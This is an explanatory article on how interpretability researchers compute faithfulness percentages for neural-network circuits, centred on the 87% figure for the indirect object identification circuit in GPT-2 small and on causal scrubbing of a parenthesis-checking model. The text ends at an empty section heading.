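# Faithfulness percentages for discovered circuits in neural networks

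## What a faithfulness percentage measures

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning research that explains the behaviour of neural networks through their internal computations. Much of its work on language models is a search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components or connections that researchers claim perform a given task. The most studied task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and proposed a circuit for it in a small language model. Researchers test such a claim by switching off everything outside the circuit. The faithfulness percentage is the share of the network's original performance on the task that remains.

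In a separate literature, "faithfulness" refers to whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which these percentages do not measure.

### Transformers as graphs

The language models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vectors, and researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention block, and the output of its MLP.

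An attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information between positions, for example from the word "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of artificial neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

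Every head and MLP takes its input from the same running total, so its input is the sum of all earlier outputs. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges connect each component to later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI and the usual subject of circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts 158 nodes in it: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token input and the logits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges. The number is so high partly because each head has three inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies from them.

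A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Some researchers specify it as a set of nodes and others as a set of edges. Edges are more exact because the circuit can include a component's connection to one later component and leave out its connection to another. Researchers also differ in what they use as nodes. Arora and colleagues use single neurons, and they count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

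### One measurement, step by step

Hanna and colleagues illustrate the procedure with subject–verb agreement. The researcher collects clean prompts that elicit the behaviour, such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the next word should be a plural verb such as "are". The researcher then pairs each one with a corrupted prompt that fits the same pattern but calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is".

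The researcher first runs the full model on the clean prompts and scores its output. A common score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a specific wrong answer ("are" minus "is"). The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted prompts and saves its activations, the values its components output. In the last run, the model receives the clean prompts again, but every edge outside the circuit carries the activation saved from the corrupted run. The researcher scores this run the same way, averages over the prompts, and divides the circuit's score by the full model's.

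In symbols, the input to a node v in the last run is the sum, over all edges from earlier nodes u, of

i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u)

where i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other edge, z(u) is the output of u in the present run, and z′(u) is its output in the corrupted run. With every i at 1, this is the full model on the clean prompt. With every i at 0, it is the model on the corrupted prompt, and this limiting case is the empty circuit. Note that z(u) need not equal the value from the undisturbed clean run, because u may itself have received a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs.

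A faithfulness percentage measures sufficiency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls a circuit causally sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with all other edges patched, and causally necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour. Testing necessity takes a separate experiment, in which the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. As *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, components elsewhere in the model may compensate once the circuit is gone, so a high faithfulness score does not establish how much the intact model depends on the circuit.

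### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation means replacing an activation so that it no longer carries information about the current input. The replacement can come from several places.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a kind of constant offset, and replacing that output with zero then disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task.

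Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts and keeps what they share. If a head outputs a different name for each sentence, its average no longer identifies any of the names but still indicates that the output is a name. The choice of prompts therefore matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

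Resample ablation, also called activation patching, uses the activation from another prompt, as in the procedure above. The advantage is that the component only takes values it would produce on some input. What the ablation removes depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts affects components that deal with the person, but not components that only represent that the answer is a country, since this is true for both. The corrupted prompt therefore helps define the task. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that if the corrupted prompt for IOI swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

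Researchers still disagree about which replacement is right. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that even resample ablation can give one circuit a higher score than another that reproduces more of the model's behaviour.

### The two formulas

Write m for the average score on the chosen metric, C for the circuit, M for the full model and "empty" for the empty circuit. Studies report one of two figures:

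plain ratio = m(C) / m(M)

normalised ratio = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that the 87% for the IOI circuit is a plain ratio of logit differences. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the normalised ratio with mean ablation. It describes the empty circuit's score as the model's "prior" performance, meaning what the model achieves with information about the task in general but none about the specific prompt. On this scale, 0% means the circuit adds nothing to that prior, and 100% means it matches the full model's score.

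If a circuit has a logit difference of 3 and the full model has a logit difference of 4, the plain ratio is 3/4, or 75%. The normalised ratio also depends on the empty circuit's score. If that score is 1, the normalised ratio is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%. If it is −1, the ratio is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 80%. The three percentages differ only because each uses a different zero point.

If R is the plain ratio and e is the empty circuit's score as a fraction of the full model's, the normalised ratio is (R − e)/(1 − e). It equals R when e is zero. For a circuit that falls short of the full model, the normalised ratio is lower than R when e is positive and higher when e is negative.

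The sign of e depends largely on the prompts. In the IOI data of Hanna and colleagues, the corrupted sentence replaces the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so the empty circuit scores near zero. In their agreement data, the corrupted sentence reverses the correct answer, so the empty circuit's score is negative. If the reversal were perfect, the empty circuit in the invented example would score −4 and the normalised ratio would be 7/8, or 88%. Under mean ablation, the score can be positive when most prompts share the same answer, because the averages still favour that answer.

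A normalised figure also depends on which components researchers ablate to set the 0% point. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests circuits made of MLP neurons. The circuit run leaves all attention heads and the MLPs of the first 16 layers intact, but the run that sets the 0% point ablates all heads and all MLP neurons. A circuit with no neurons would therefore probably score above 0%, so some of the reported percentage may come from components outside the circuit.

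Even the plain ratio depends on whether researchers average the scores before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 7.5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 5 and 1. The averages are 4 and 3, which give a ratio of 75%. Dividing first gives 67% and 200%, which average to 133%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which keeps prompts with a tiny full-model score from dominating the result.

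### Other metrics

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components contribute to it roughly additively, and anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. One weakness is that damage to the model that lowers the wrong answer's logit looks like an improvement.

Researchers also use several other metrics. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The normalised ratio computed on losses is called loss recovered. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Khadka's score is 1 − KL/KL(cut), where KL compares the circuit's next-token probabilities with the full model's, and KL(cut) compares the empty circuit's with the full model's. Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit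 and the full model give the same top answer.

These metrics can disagree widely about the same runs. Suppose that the vocabulary held only two names and that every prompt gave the logit differences of the invented example, with the empty circuit at 1:

| Metric | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Probability of the right name | 98.2% | 95.3% | 73.1% | 88% |
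| Loss | 0.0181 | 0.0486 | 0.3133 | 90% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.2412 | 95% |
| Agreement with the full model's answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | undefined (0/0) |

The percentages differ between metrics because of the shape of the softmax. Once the right name is far ahead, another point of logit difference hardly changes its probability, so the point that the circuit lacks hardly changes its score on any metric built from probabilities. Agreement is the same for the circuit and the empty circuit here, since both put the right name first.

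Faithfulness percentages based on loss can also mislead, as *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) describes. When a model is confident and usually right, its loss under full ablation can be so large that even a poor circuit recovers nearly all of it. Suppose the loss is 0.02 for the full model, 10 for the empty circuit and 1 for the circuit being tested. The circuit recovers 90% of the loss, but it gives the right answer a probability of only 37%, compared with the full model's 98%. The paper suggests the loss of a uniform guess as a better reference. If a uniform guess between the two names (loss 0.69) is the zero point, the same circuit scores −46%.

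The KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, including variation unrelated to the task. Some studies therefore report more than one metric. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness with the KL divergence and separately reports how often the correct token is among the circuit's top one, five or ten predictions.

### Scores below 0% and above 100%

Either formula can give a percentage outside the range 0 to 100. The plain ratio is negative when the circuit gives the wrong answer the higher logit. The normalised ratio is negative when the circuit scores lower than the empty circuit, even if it still favours the right answer. For example, if the full model scores 4 and the empty circuit scores 1, a circuit that scores 0.5 has a faithfulness of −17%.

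Scores above 100% usually mean that the circuit omits components that work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found attention heads of this kind in GPT-2 small. Suppose that contributions add up, and that the helpful components add 6 points of logit difference while the opposing ones subtract 2, leaving the full model with 4. A circuit with 5 of the helpful points and no opposing components has a plain ratio of 125%. One with 4 of the helpful points scores exactly 100%, although it lacks a third of the helpful contribution and all of the opposition. Heimersheim and Nanda call judging a circuit under these conditions an unsolved problem.

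Some measures count any departure from the full model as an error. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the absolute difference between the circuit's output and the full model's over all prompts, divide it by the same average for the empty circuit, and subtract the result from 1. This "proportion explained" cannot exceed 100% but can fall below 0%, and the same is true of Khadka's KL score. If every prompt gives a circuit score of 5, a full-model score of 4 and an empty-circuit score of 1, the proportion explained is 67%, while the normalised ratio is 133%.

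Which of the two figures is more useful depends on the researcher's goal. Mueller and colleagues observe that studies use "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help performance and for finding every component that affects it, in either direction. Their benchmark scores circuits separately for each goal, over a range of circuit sizes. A higher normalised ratio is always better for the first goal. The score for the second is the distance from 100%, so a circuit at 133% is as far off as one at 67%.

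## The 87% reported for indirect object identification

The 87% for the IOI circuit comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research. Most earlier work in mechanistic interpretability covered either simple behaviours in small models or complicated ones in broad outline. Wang and colleagues tried to explain one natural behaviour of a real language model from input to prediction.

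### The task and the prompts

An IOI sentence introduces two people in its first clause. In the second, one of them gives or says something to the other, and the sentence stops just before the recipient's name. The person named twice is the subject (John in the example with Mary and John), and the other person is the indirect object (Mary).

The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates. In one template, two friends find an object somewhere and one gives it to the other. In another, they have a long argument and then one speaks to the other. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so prompts from the same template have the same part of the sentence at each position. Each template has one version with the subject first and one with the indirect object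 first, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the first name.

Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, or odds of about 35 to 1. It ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because much of the rest went to words other than the two names. The logit difference doesn't include those words, so the 87% concerns only the choice between the two names.

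For the mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names, the researchers computed a separate average for each template because the eighth token, for example, might be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Averaging within a template preserves this grammatical information. The researchers also treated a head at each token position as a separate node, so they could keep a head in the circuit at the position where it seemed to matter and ablate it everywhere else.

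### The algorithm and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three steps. It identifies the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They assigned 26 attention heads in seven classes to this algorithm:

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the subject to the token after its first mention |
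| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look back from the subject's second mention to its first, and signal that the name has recurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same recurrence by another route, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name mover heads away from the subject |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the indirect object and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to the indirect object and lower its logit |
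| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over from the name mover heads when these are ablated |

The researchers describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. Each head counts at only one position, so the figure fits sentences of about 16 tokens. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads. The abstract in a record of the paper's 2023 publication at the machine learning conference ICLR gives 28 heads instead of 26.

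### Tracing the circuit

The researchers worked backwards from the logits using a method they called path patching, which measures a head's direct effect on a chosen target, excluding effects that pass through other heads. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three random names. They then ran the IOI sentence again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the three-name run, held all other heads at their original outputs, and saved the target's resulting value. In a last run, they inserted the saved value at the target and measured the change in the logit difference.

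With the logits as the target, three heads in the later layers caused a large drop. The researchers called these name mover heads. On average, they placed 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they copy names, the researchers applied each head's weights directly to the model's representation of a name, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

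When the researchers patched two other heads, the logit difference rose instead. These negative name mover heads also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model hedge, which would avoid a very high loss when a prediction is wrong.

The researchers then searched for heads that influence the name mover heads and found the four S-inhibition heads, which affect where the name movers attend. To test what information the S-inhibition heads pass on, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence where the two names had swapped places in the first clause. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. With outputs from a sentence that had other names in the same arrangement, the logit difference fell only to 2.45.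 The S-inhibition heads therefore seem to pass on mainly where the subject first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

The evidence for the three-step algorithm comes from experiments like these rather than from the faithfulness test. That test only measures how much of the model's performance remains when all other heads are ablated, so its result doesn't depend on what researchers believe the 26 heads do. Causal scrubbing, a later method, tests the explanation itself by replacing activations with those from other inputs.

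### How 3.56 becomes 87%

Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as the absolute difference between the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit:

|m(M) − m(C)| = 0.46

0.46 / 3.56 = 13%

They concluded that the circuit achieves the other 87% of the model's performance, so its logit difference is 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10. The circuit therefore favours the right name by odds of about 22 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 for the full model.

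The researchers did not subtract the score of an empty circuit, but this should make little difference. With every head ablated, nothing carries the names in the current prompt to the last position. The model may still prefer some names to others, but the researchers assigned names to the two roles at random, so these preferences cancel out over many prompts. The empty circuit should therefore score close to zero, which would keep the normalised ratio close to 87%.

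A table in the paper's appendix does not match this figure. It lists the circuit's logit difference before and after removing various heads, and the value for the whole circuit is 2.62, not 3.10. With that value, the circuit recovers 74% of the full model's performance. Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### What the test left running

The researchers ablated only attention heads. The 12 MLPs, the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions) and the layer norms (steps that rescale a vector before it enters a component) ran normally, so the 87% measures how well the 26 heads perform together with these parts.

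Wang and colleagues focused on heads because the task requires moving a name from one position to another, which only heads can do. A brief check in the appendix shows that the MLPs matter too. When the researchers ablated one MLP at a time, the model still did well, except that ablating the first changed the sign of the logit difference. But when they ablated all the MLPs except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, or −31% of its original value, even though every attention head was intact. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, although no single one appears to be. The 26 heads would very probably fail the task if the MLPs were ablated along with the other heads.

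The test also did not check the connections between the heads. Miller and colleagues, who re-measured the circuit, point out that Wang and colleagues specified it by its edges but evaluated it by ablating nodes. Every head in the circuit could still influence every later head in it, including along connections that Wang's team had left out of their diagram.

### The discovery of the backup heads

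Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work. To find out whether they had missed any, the researchers ablated all three name mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected given that these heads had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name.

Path patching in this damaged model showed that some heads that had previously contributed little were now the main source of the right answer. The negative heads also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them now increased it. Both changes helped maintain the logit difference.

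The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name mover heads, choosing those that belonged to no other class and changed the logit difference by more than 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both people and copy both names, one favors the subject, and one attends to the subject's second mention and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the compensation stems from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards networks that can cope with damage.

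The backup heads show a problem with testing a circuit only as a whole. They contribute little while the name movers work, so a circuit without them can score well. But that circuit would misrepresent how the model behaves once the name movers are removed.

### Completeness

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented model that runs two identical circuits, C1 and C2, in parallel. The model combines their results with an OR operation, so it succeeds if either circuit works. A researcher who finds only C1 will measure perfect faithfulness because C1 can do the task alone, even though the model also uses C2.

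In 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues explained in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* why common search methods tend to miss part of such a structure. These methods ablate a connection and keep it if the output changes. In an OR, ablating one branch changes little as long as the other remains, so a search for a small circuit will discard one of the two. The problem does not arise when a component needs all its inputs (AND) or when each input contributes a separate share (which they call an ADDER), because removing any one input then changes the output. They also found that ORs in language models typically join backup paths for the same function, as Wang and colleagues had found among the name movers.

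The completeness criterion addresses this by requiring the circuit and the full model to stay alike under damage. Let K be any subset of the circuit's heads. The researcher removes K from both the circuit and the full model, and compares them:

incompleteness score = |m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

The score should be small for every K. When K is empty, the score equals the faithfulness gap of 0.46. If the researcher in the invented example sets K to all of C1, nothing remains of the proposed circuit, but the full model still has C2 and succeeds. The score is then large, which shows that the proposed circuit is missing C2.

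A circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 subsets, or about 67 million, so the researchers could only test a sample. They tried random subsets and subsets made up of a whole class, such as all the name movers. Both methods gave only small incompleteness scores. They also ran a greedy search, which builds K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. It found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference.

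It is a coincidence that this is also 87%. The circuit's own score is 3.10, while 3.09 is the largest gap between the circuit and the model when both lost the same heads. The two runs differ only in whether the heads outside the circuit are active or ablated, so those heads must account for the whole gap. They make a difference of 0.46 when the circuit is intact and up to 3.09 when parts of it are missing. The 13% remainder therefore greatly understates the effect the omitted heads can have.

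The search did not reveal what was missing. The subsets it found mix heads from different classes. One, for example, consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these subsets and left them to future work.

Chen and colleagues warn that results based on too few subsets are unreliable, and the contrast between the random and greedy subsets supports them. They prefer to ablate the entire circuit within the full model and measure how far performance falls. This takes a single comparison, but it can miss other gaps in the circuit. Ablating the whole IOI circuit would disable the S-inhibition heads along with the name movers. The model might then fail because nothing steers attention away from the subject, even if it still contained backup name movers the researchers had overlooked.

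### Minimality

A circuit could pass the completeness test simply by including the entire model. The minimality criterion guards against this by requiring every head in the circuit to make a difference. Removing one head from the intact circuit is not a fair test, since a backup may hide the effect. For each head v, the researchers therefore looked for a set K of other heads such that removing v after K changes the score substantially:

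minimality score = |m(C without K and v) − m(C without K)|

Suppose the circuit in the invented example contains both C1 and C2. Removing a head from C1 has no effect while C2 still works. If the researcher removes C2 first, the same head becomes necessary, which justifies including it in the circuit.

Every head in the IOI circuit reached a minimality score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. For two of the backup heads, removal changed the circuit's score only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after other name movers and the negative heads had been removed. The criterion also counts changes in either direction, so a head can qualify for inclusion even if removing it raises the circuit's score, as happened when removing the third name mover after two others raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

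Minimality is much easier to satisfy than completeness, because a head passes minimality if the researchers can find one favourable K, whereas a circuit fails completeness if even one unfavourable K exists. The IOI circuit passed minimality but failed completeness when the researchers searched for an unfavourable K.

### A smaller circuit with a better percentage

For comparison, the researchers evaluated what they called a naive circuit. Its 13 heads, half as many as in the full IOI circuit, are the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. It has no backup or negative heads.

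The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A gap of 0.1 is about 3% of the model's 3.56. Because the gap is an absolute value, the naive circuit could have recovered about 97% of the model's performance or overshot it at about 103%. Either way, this smaller circuit is closer to 100% than the full circuit the researchers proposed.

The naive circuit probably reaches 97% because two omissions offset each other. It omits both negative heads, and the appendix table shows that removing these from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, which is 114% of the full model's. It also omits 11 other heads, several of which support the right name. If losing those 11 lowers the score by between 0.4 and 0.6, the result is within about 0.1 of the full model's 3.56. Losses of this size are plausible, because once the negative heads are gone, removing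 one of the omitted induction heads lowers the score from 4.07 to 3.33, and removing the other lowers it to 3.83. However, Wang and colleagues did not break the naive circuit's score down in this way, and the effects of removing several heads need not add up.

The completeness test distinguished the two circuits when it removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. In both cases, the full model kept far more of its performance than the naive circuit did. Without the name movers, the model can still use its backup heads, but the naive circuit has nothing left that copies names. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. The evidence for the larger circuit therefore comes from the milder forms of the test, and a researcher who compared only the faithfulness percentages would have picked the naive circuit.

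### What the researchers claimed and what they left open

Wang and colleagues claimed that the 26 heads complete "the bulk of this task". They wrote that, to their knowledge, the study was the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. They also used their account to design sentences that mislead the model. They acknowledged that the three criteria support their explanation but also point to gaps in it, and that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

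Some of these gaps concern the heads they identified. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. For lack of time, they also skipped several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, including whether the weights of the duplicate token heads work as a detector of repeated tokens. They left open how the backup heads come to compensate, and what the MLPs and layer norms contribute.

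It was also unclear how far the findings would extend to larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size, the researchers again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits. Some of these heads attended to neither of the two names, which suggests that the larger model does something more complicated than copying the name it attends to.

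## Causal scrubbing of three hand-found explanations

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test that, unlike the faithfulness test for the IOI circuit, depends on what researchers believe each part of the model does. The researcher states which parts matter and what information each one carries. An algorithm then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. If performance falls, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

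The researchers at Redwood applied causal scrubbing to a small model that checks parentheses and to a small language model that completes repeated text. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on the IOI study, later applied the method to the IOI circuit.

### An explanation as a second graph

The model is one computational graph, and the explanation is a second, simpler one. Each node of the explanation corresponds to one node of the model and computes a feature a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3. Every connection in the explanation must also exist in the model. Researchers may first rewrite the model in a more convenient form, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as its output stays the same on every input in the dataset.

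The explanation is only that two inputs with the same value of the feature are interchangeable at that node. It does not specify which activation stands for "greater than 3".

Redwood Research illustrates this with an invented model that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and another node, C, do not matter. This explanation permits two kinds of swap:

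- **Swaps between equivalent inputs.** The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number greater than 3, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other.
- **Swaps of anything the explanation leaves out.** C's activation can come from any input at all. So can the second and third numbers that A receives, since only the first should affect it.

The same input may need different replacements on different paths through the model. The algorithm therefore treats the model as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. It works backwards from the output:

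1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. Look at the nodes that feed into the output. For each node in the explanation, draw a random input that has the same value of that node's feature as the reference input. For all the nodes that the explanation omits, draw one unrestricted input and use their activations on it.
3. Repeat this for each node in the explanation, with its newly drawn input in place of the reference input, until every path reaches the model's inputs.
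4. Compute the model's output from the resulting mixture and score it against the correct answer for the reference input.

The researchers average the score over many reference inputs. They call the model with all these swaps the scrubbed model.

The algorithm makes all the swaps in the same run, so it gives a single score for the whole explanation. A more detailed explanation usually permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail. An explanation can instead treat the whole model as one node that computes the right answer. It then permits only swaps between outputs with the same correct answer, which leave the average loss unchanged, so it scores 100% without revealing anything about the model's internals.

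### Why the researchers resample

When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output carries none of the information about the current input that the task requires, rather than that later components ignore the output. Redwood Research argues that resample ablation is the most direct test of this claim. An activation from a random input has the usual properties of the component's activations but no connection to the correct answer.

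Zero and mean ablation can give a component a value that it never takes in practice, with unpredictable effects. For example, if a model predicts a number and an irrelevant component's average activation happens to push the prediction up, mean ablation will make that component look useful on inputs where the prediction is already too high and harmful where it is too low.

These ablations also remove variation. The researchers imagine a model trained with dropout that normally uses modules M1 and M2, but switches from M2 to M3 when M2's output is zero. Zero ablation of M2 activates this backup, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resample ablation instead gives the model a misleading value from M2, so performance falls.

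### One input through the parenthesis checker

The parenthesis checker is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers tested it on random strings, of which about 26% were balanced. Its accuracy was 99.99% and its loss was 0.0003.

A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. From earlier work on the model, the researchers believed that different heads handle these two conditions. They number heads by layer and then by position within the layer, starting from zero:

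- Head 0.0 measures the proportion of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the string. MLPs turn these proportions into yes-or-no results.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report whether the two kinds of parenthesis are equally numerous and the string starts with an opening one (the count test).
- Head 2.1 reports whether the string avoids having more opening than closing parentheses at any point from the right (the horizon test).

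Their broad claim is that only the direct contributions of heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 to the final output matter. Take "(())" as the reference input. It passes both tests, and its correct answer is "balanced". The algorithm might draw these replacements:

| Part of the model | What the replacement must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | Pass the count test | "())(()" |
| Head 2.0 | Pass the count test | "()))((" |
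| Head 2.1 | Pass the horizon test | "()))" |
| Everything else | Nothing | ")(((" |

None of these four strings is balanced. If the explanation is correct, the scrubbed model should still output "balanced", because heads 1.0 and 2.0 indicate a pass on the count test and head 2.1 indicates a pass on the horizon test.

Under a more detailed explanation, heads 1.0 and 2.0 also use specific inputs: head 0.0's output at the first parenthesis and the embedding of that parenthesis. The algorithm therefore continues upstream from "())(()". It can take head 0.0's output from any string that passes the count test, such as "()()", and the embedding from any string that starts with an opening parenthesis, such as "((((". For the most detailed explanation, one run combines up to 51 strings.

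### From a loss of 1.22 to 72%

The researchers report loss recovered, with a zero point they obtained by shuffling the model's outputs at random among the strings. This gave a loss of 4.30:

loss recovered = (4.30 − scrubbed loss) / (4.30 − 0.0003)

They first tested a slightly incorrect version of the broad claim, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 only check for equal numbers. The scrubbed loss was 0.52 (88% recovered). When they added that these heads also check the first parenthesis, the loss fell to 0.30 (93% recovered). They point out that the 88% alone would not have revealed the mistake. Most strings give the same result under both versions of the test, so the incorrect version permits few harmful swaps.

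The more detailed claim about heads 1.0 and 2.0 recovered 88%. To check the role of head 0.0, the researchers also gave these heads its output on a random string, and the scrubbed model still recovered 84%. So only about 4 of the 88 percentage points depend on head 0.0 supplying the right information along this path.

To test head 2.1 in detail, the researchers drew a separate string for each position of its input. This recovered only 77%. The head checks for a failure anywhere in the string, so a misleading signal at one of up to 40 positions can make it flag a balanced string as unbalanced. They then accounted for head 0.0 attending somewhat to earlier parentheses as well as later ones, which raised the score to 84%.

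Combining the detailed claims about all three heads gave a loss of 1.22:

(4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 3.08 / 4.2997 = 72%

The errors were roughly additive. The separate tests of the two detailed claims gave losses of 0.53 and 0.68, which add up to 1.21.

### A different zero point for the same explanation

Shuffling produces a high loss because the model is very confident. About 39% of the shuffled outputs give the wrong answer, so a total loss of 4.30 corresponds to an average of about 11 per wrong answer. A loss of 11 means the correct answer was given a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000.

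A guesser who knows only that 26% of strings are balanced can do much better by giving that probability every time:

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573

With this constant guess as the zero point, the combined explanation scores

(0.573 − 1.22) / (0.573 − 0.0003) = −113%

The next table applies both zero points to the reported losses. The last column normalises accuracy instead, with the shuffled model's 61% as the zero point.

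| Explanation | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered from shuffling | Loss recovered from a constant guess | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claim, equal numbers only | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% | 69% |
| Broad claim, full count test | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% | 77% |
| Detail on heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% | 67% |
| Detail on head 2.1 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% | 69% |
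| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% | 54% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% | 33% |

A constant guess that doesn't depend on the string recovers 87% of the loss on the researchers' own scale. An explanation that recovers 88% is barely better than this, and one that recovers 72% is considerably worse.

Changing the zero point keeps the explanations in the same order but changes the apparent distance between them. The correction to the count test is worth 5 percentage points on the original scale and 39 on the other. Changing the metric can affect the order. For example, the broad claim with equal numbers only and the detailed claim about head 2.1 have different losses but the same accuracy.

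The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included the constant guess in their comparison. They still considered the result meaningful. Scrubbing preserves the model's extreme confidence, so every error incurs a large penalty, but the scrubbed outputs still contain information about the correct answer. They expected that a simple rescaling of these outputs, fitted to the data, would do much better than a constant guess.

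The reported accuracy supports them to some extent. Suppose that a guesser adopts the scrubbed model's answer each time but gives it a probability of only 82%, which is how often it is correct. The loss is then

−(0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18) = 0.471

This scores 18% on the scale where a constant guess is zero. The −113% therefore reflects overconfidence as well as missing information. But the rescaling is not part of the model, and the explanation is supposed to account for the model's low loss, which comes partly from its justified confidence. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

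### Induction heads

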